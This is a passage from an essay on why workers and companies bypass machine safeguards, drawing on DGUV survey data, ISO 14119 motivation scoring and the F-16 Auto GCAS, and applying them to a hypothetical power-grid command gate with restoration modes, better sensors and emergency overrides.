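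DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a newer survey that covers more industries, with responses from 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that workers had disabled safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, permanently on 10 per cent and temporarily on 17.2 per cent. The estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6 per cent. The two surveys are hard to compare because the older one covers devices and the newer one covers machines. Both rely on estimates, not inspections of a random sample. Still, they suggest that disabling safeguards is common in many workplaces.

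The differences within the newer survey are more useful than the totals:

- About 45 per cent of respondents said that workers often or permanently disabled movable guards, such as doors. Only 15 per cent said this about devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when somebody reaches in. DGUV explains that workers find these less of a hindrance.
- Workers disabled safeguards most often to find and clear faults, which 63 per cent of respondents named. Setting up and repairing machines followed, at just over half each.
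- Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents put the share of affected machines at 33 per cent, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere. About 37 per cent of respondents in the tolerant companies knew of an accident caused by a disabled safeguard, twice the share in the others.

Tolerant managers may also run companies that are careless in other ways, so the last comparison does not isolate the effect of tolerance. But half of all respondents said a superior had known about a disabled safeguard. For a grid company, this suggests that the greatest danger of a bypass comes from a practice that the control room's managers know about, rather than from a rogue employee.

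### Scoring the temptation

Researchers at the German insurers' institute turned these findings into a method for predicting which guards people will disable. The method became part of ISO 14119, the international standard on switches and locks for machine guards. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), has a chapter on designing machines to "minimize the motivation to defeat" these devices and an annex on that motivation.

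In the web version of the assessment, described in DGUV's *MaSeM*, the assessor lists the machine's operating modes, its protective devices and every task that people carry out in the protected area. For each task, the assessor records what a worker would gain by disabling the device, such as higher output or a better view. DGUV's *A new app* (2018) explains that even a minor benefit indicates an incentive to disable it. It also says that the machine is unsafe if the operating mode does not permit the task or a worker cannot do it with the device switched on, however low the scores for the other benefits are.

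The table applies the method to the grid's decision module in two operating modes. In the second mode, a fault has disconnected a line. The module has a hypothetical flaw: its world model assumes that the line is in service, so the module rejects every command.

| | Normal dispatch on a windy day | Restoring supply after a line fault |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Meet the city's demand cheaply | Reconnect a district |
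| Does the mode permit the task? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it possible with the module on? | Yes, within the 500 MW limit | No |
| Gain from a bypass | £1,000 an hour from an extra 25 MW | Customers get power back sooner |
| Result | Strong incentive | Unsafe design |
| Remedy | Let the company keep less of the saving, or free capacity safely | A certified restoration mode |

The method shows that restoration needs attention before normal dispatch, where an engineer looking only at money would concentrate. During restoration, staff would have to bypass the module to do their job. After a few successful restorations, they might come to see the module as something to switch off whenever the grid is in trouble.

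A restoration mode would have its own certificate and its own world model, with some lines out of service. It might also allow higher line temperatures for a short time, which would tempt operators to use it on ordinary days. DGUV's guide says that designers should make it difficult or impossible to misuse special modes during regular operation. The system could allow restoration mode only after protective equipment reports a fault, and end it once the line is back in service.

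There is little evidence on how well the scoring works. In the Canadian study, five safety practitioners tried a tool based on the method on 18 machines in four plants and gave it an overall satisfaction score of 82 per cent. This shows that they found it usable, but the researchers did not test whether workers later disabled fewer guards.

### A safeguard that pilots leave on

The American F-16 fighter has a safeguard designed around this problem. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target. Such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Earlier systems warned the pilot, but a warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and frequent false alarms teach pilots to ignore it.

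The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. The designers ranked avoiding collisions below doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. Air Combat Command, which oversees much of the US Air Force's fighter fleet, says the system should activate only when needed to prevent a crash. It therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so pilots can fly low and steeply without interference. Defence Blog notes that they can also override it.

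The Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014. Within four months it had saved two pilots, according to Air Force Magazine. It pulled the first out of a steep attack a split second before he would have hit the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force laboratory's page puts the totals at 12 and 11, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. The two organisations built and promoted the system, but a pilot who wakes up in a climbing aircraft is fairly direct evidence that it works, and also shows that the pilot had left it on.

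The grid's decision module could follow the same principle by blocking a command only if the backup could no longer reach a safe state afterwards, as in the black-box Simplex design. A module that blocked every command near the limit would intervene far more often and give operators more reason to switch it off.

Late intervention leaves less room for error. If the terrain map is wrong by 50 metres, a system that waits until the last moment may wait too long. Pilots also have a much stronger reason than a grid company to leave their safeguard on. A pilot gains nothing by hitting the ground, but the company in the example earns £4 million a year by overloading its line and pays for only a tenth of the damage from a blackout. Removing needless interruptions would make the company less tempted to bypass the module, but it could still profit from the commands that the module rightly blocks.

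### More capacity at the same risk

The company can reduce that remaining temptation by measuring its lines better. Suppose the specification allows the lines to exceed 75°C in at most one hour in 10,000, and the world model predicts their temperature with a standard error of 4°C. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the predicted temperature must stay 3.72 standard errors, or about 15°C, below the limit. If new wind sensors halve the standard error to 2°C, the required margin falls to about 7.5°C.

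On a day when the air is at 15°C, the wires may now heat up by 52.5°C instead of 45°C. Heating rises roughly with the square of the power, so if the old limit was 500 MW, the new one is

500 × √(52.5 / 45) ≈ 540 MW

At £40 per megawatt-hour and 4,000 hours a year, the extra 40 MW saves £6.4 million, which is more than the company would have gained by raising the limit to 525 MW without better evidence. The permitted risk of overheating stays the same.

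The calculation depends on rare errors. Sensors that are accurate on most days may be wrong on the hot, still days that matter, and a normal distribution fitted to ordinary days would not show this. The company would also earn £6.4 million a year by claiming an error of 2°C when the true error was 4°C. American nuclear plants exceeded their licensed power for years because a meter was less accurate than its manufacturer claimed. Somebody other than the company should therefore test the sensors.

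A more precise model completely removes the temptation to raise the limit only if the limit stops binding. With a limit of 540 MW, if the windy region has only 540 MW to send, a higher limit saves nothing and the shadow price is zero. But if the region has 700 MW to send, each extra megawatt still saves £40 an hour, and the company has as much reason as before to ask for a higher limit. A second line or a large battery near the city could make up the 160 MW difference, but would cost much more than sensors.

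### Approved changes and emergencies

These designs can stop the company from acting alone, but a change can still go through if enough key holders approve it. If the regulator, the specification's owner and the consumer organisation all want lower bills, they can sign a looser specification, and the gate will enforce it as strictly as the old one. They may well want this during an energy crisis, when fuel is expensive and the limit costs the public most. A neighbouring grid operator may not be any more independent, because it may buy power over the same line.

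Choosing key holders with different interests would help, for example by including an insurer that pays for blackouts and gains nothing from cheap power. A waiting period also gives opponents time to organise and lets a crisis pass before the change takes effect. But sometimes the looser limit will be right, and then the delay keeps bills high for no benefit.

Emergencies need a faster way to override the guarantee. If a storm destroys several lines and the module's model no longer matches the grid, dispatchers may have to act within minutes, with no time to collect signatures. Without an official override, they would be more likely to use an unofficial one that leaves no record.

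The override could require two people in the control room, last one hour, and notify the regulator immediately. The automatic equipment that disconnects overheating lines would stay on during the override. The company would also repay customers whatever it saved during that hour, so an override that gained £1,000 on a windy afternoon would earn it nothing. In a storm, the repayment would hardly matter to anybody trying to prevent a blackout.

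The regulator should count the overrides and ask what the staff were trying to do each time. If dispatchers use the override twice a year, in severe storms, it is working as intended. If they use it twice a week to reconnect customers after minor faults, the designers have probably left out an operating mode that the control room needs.
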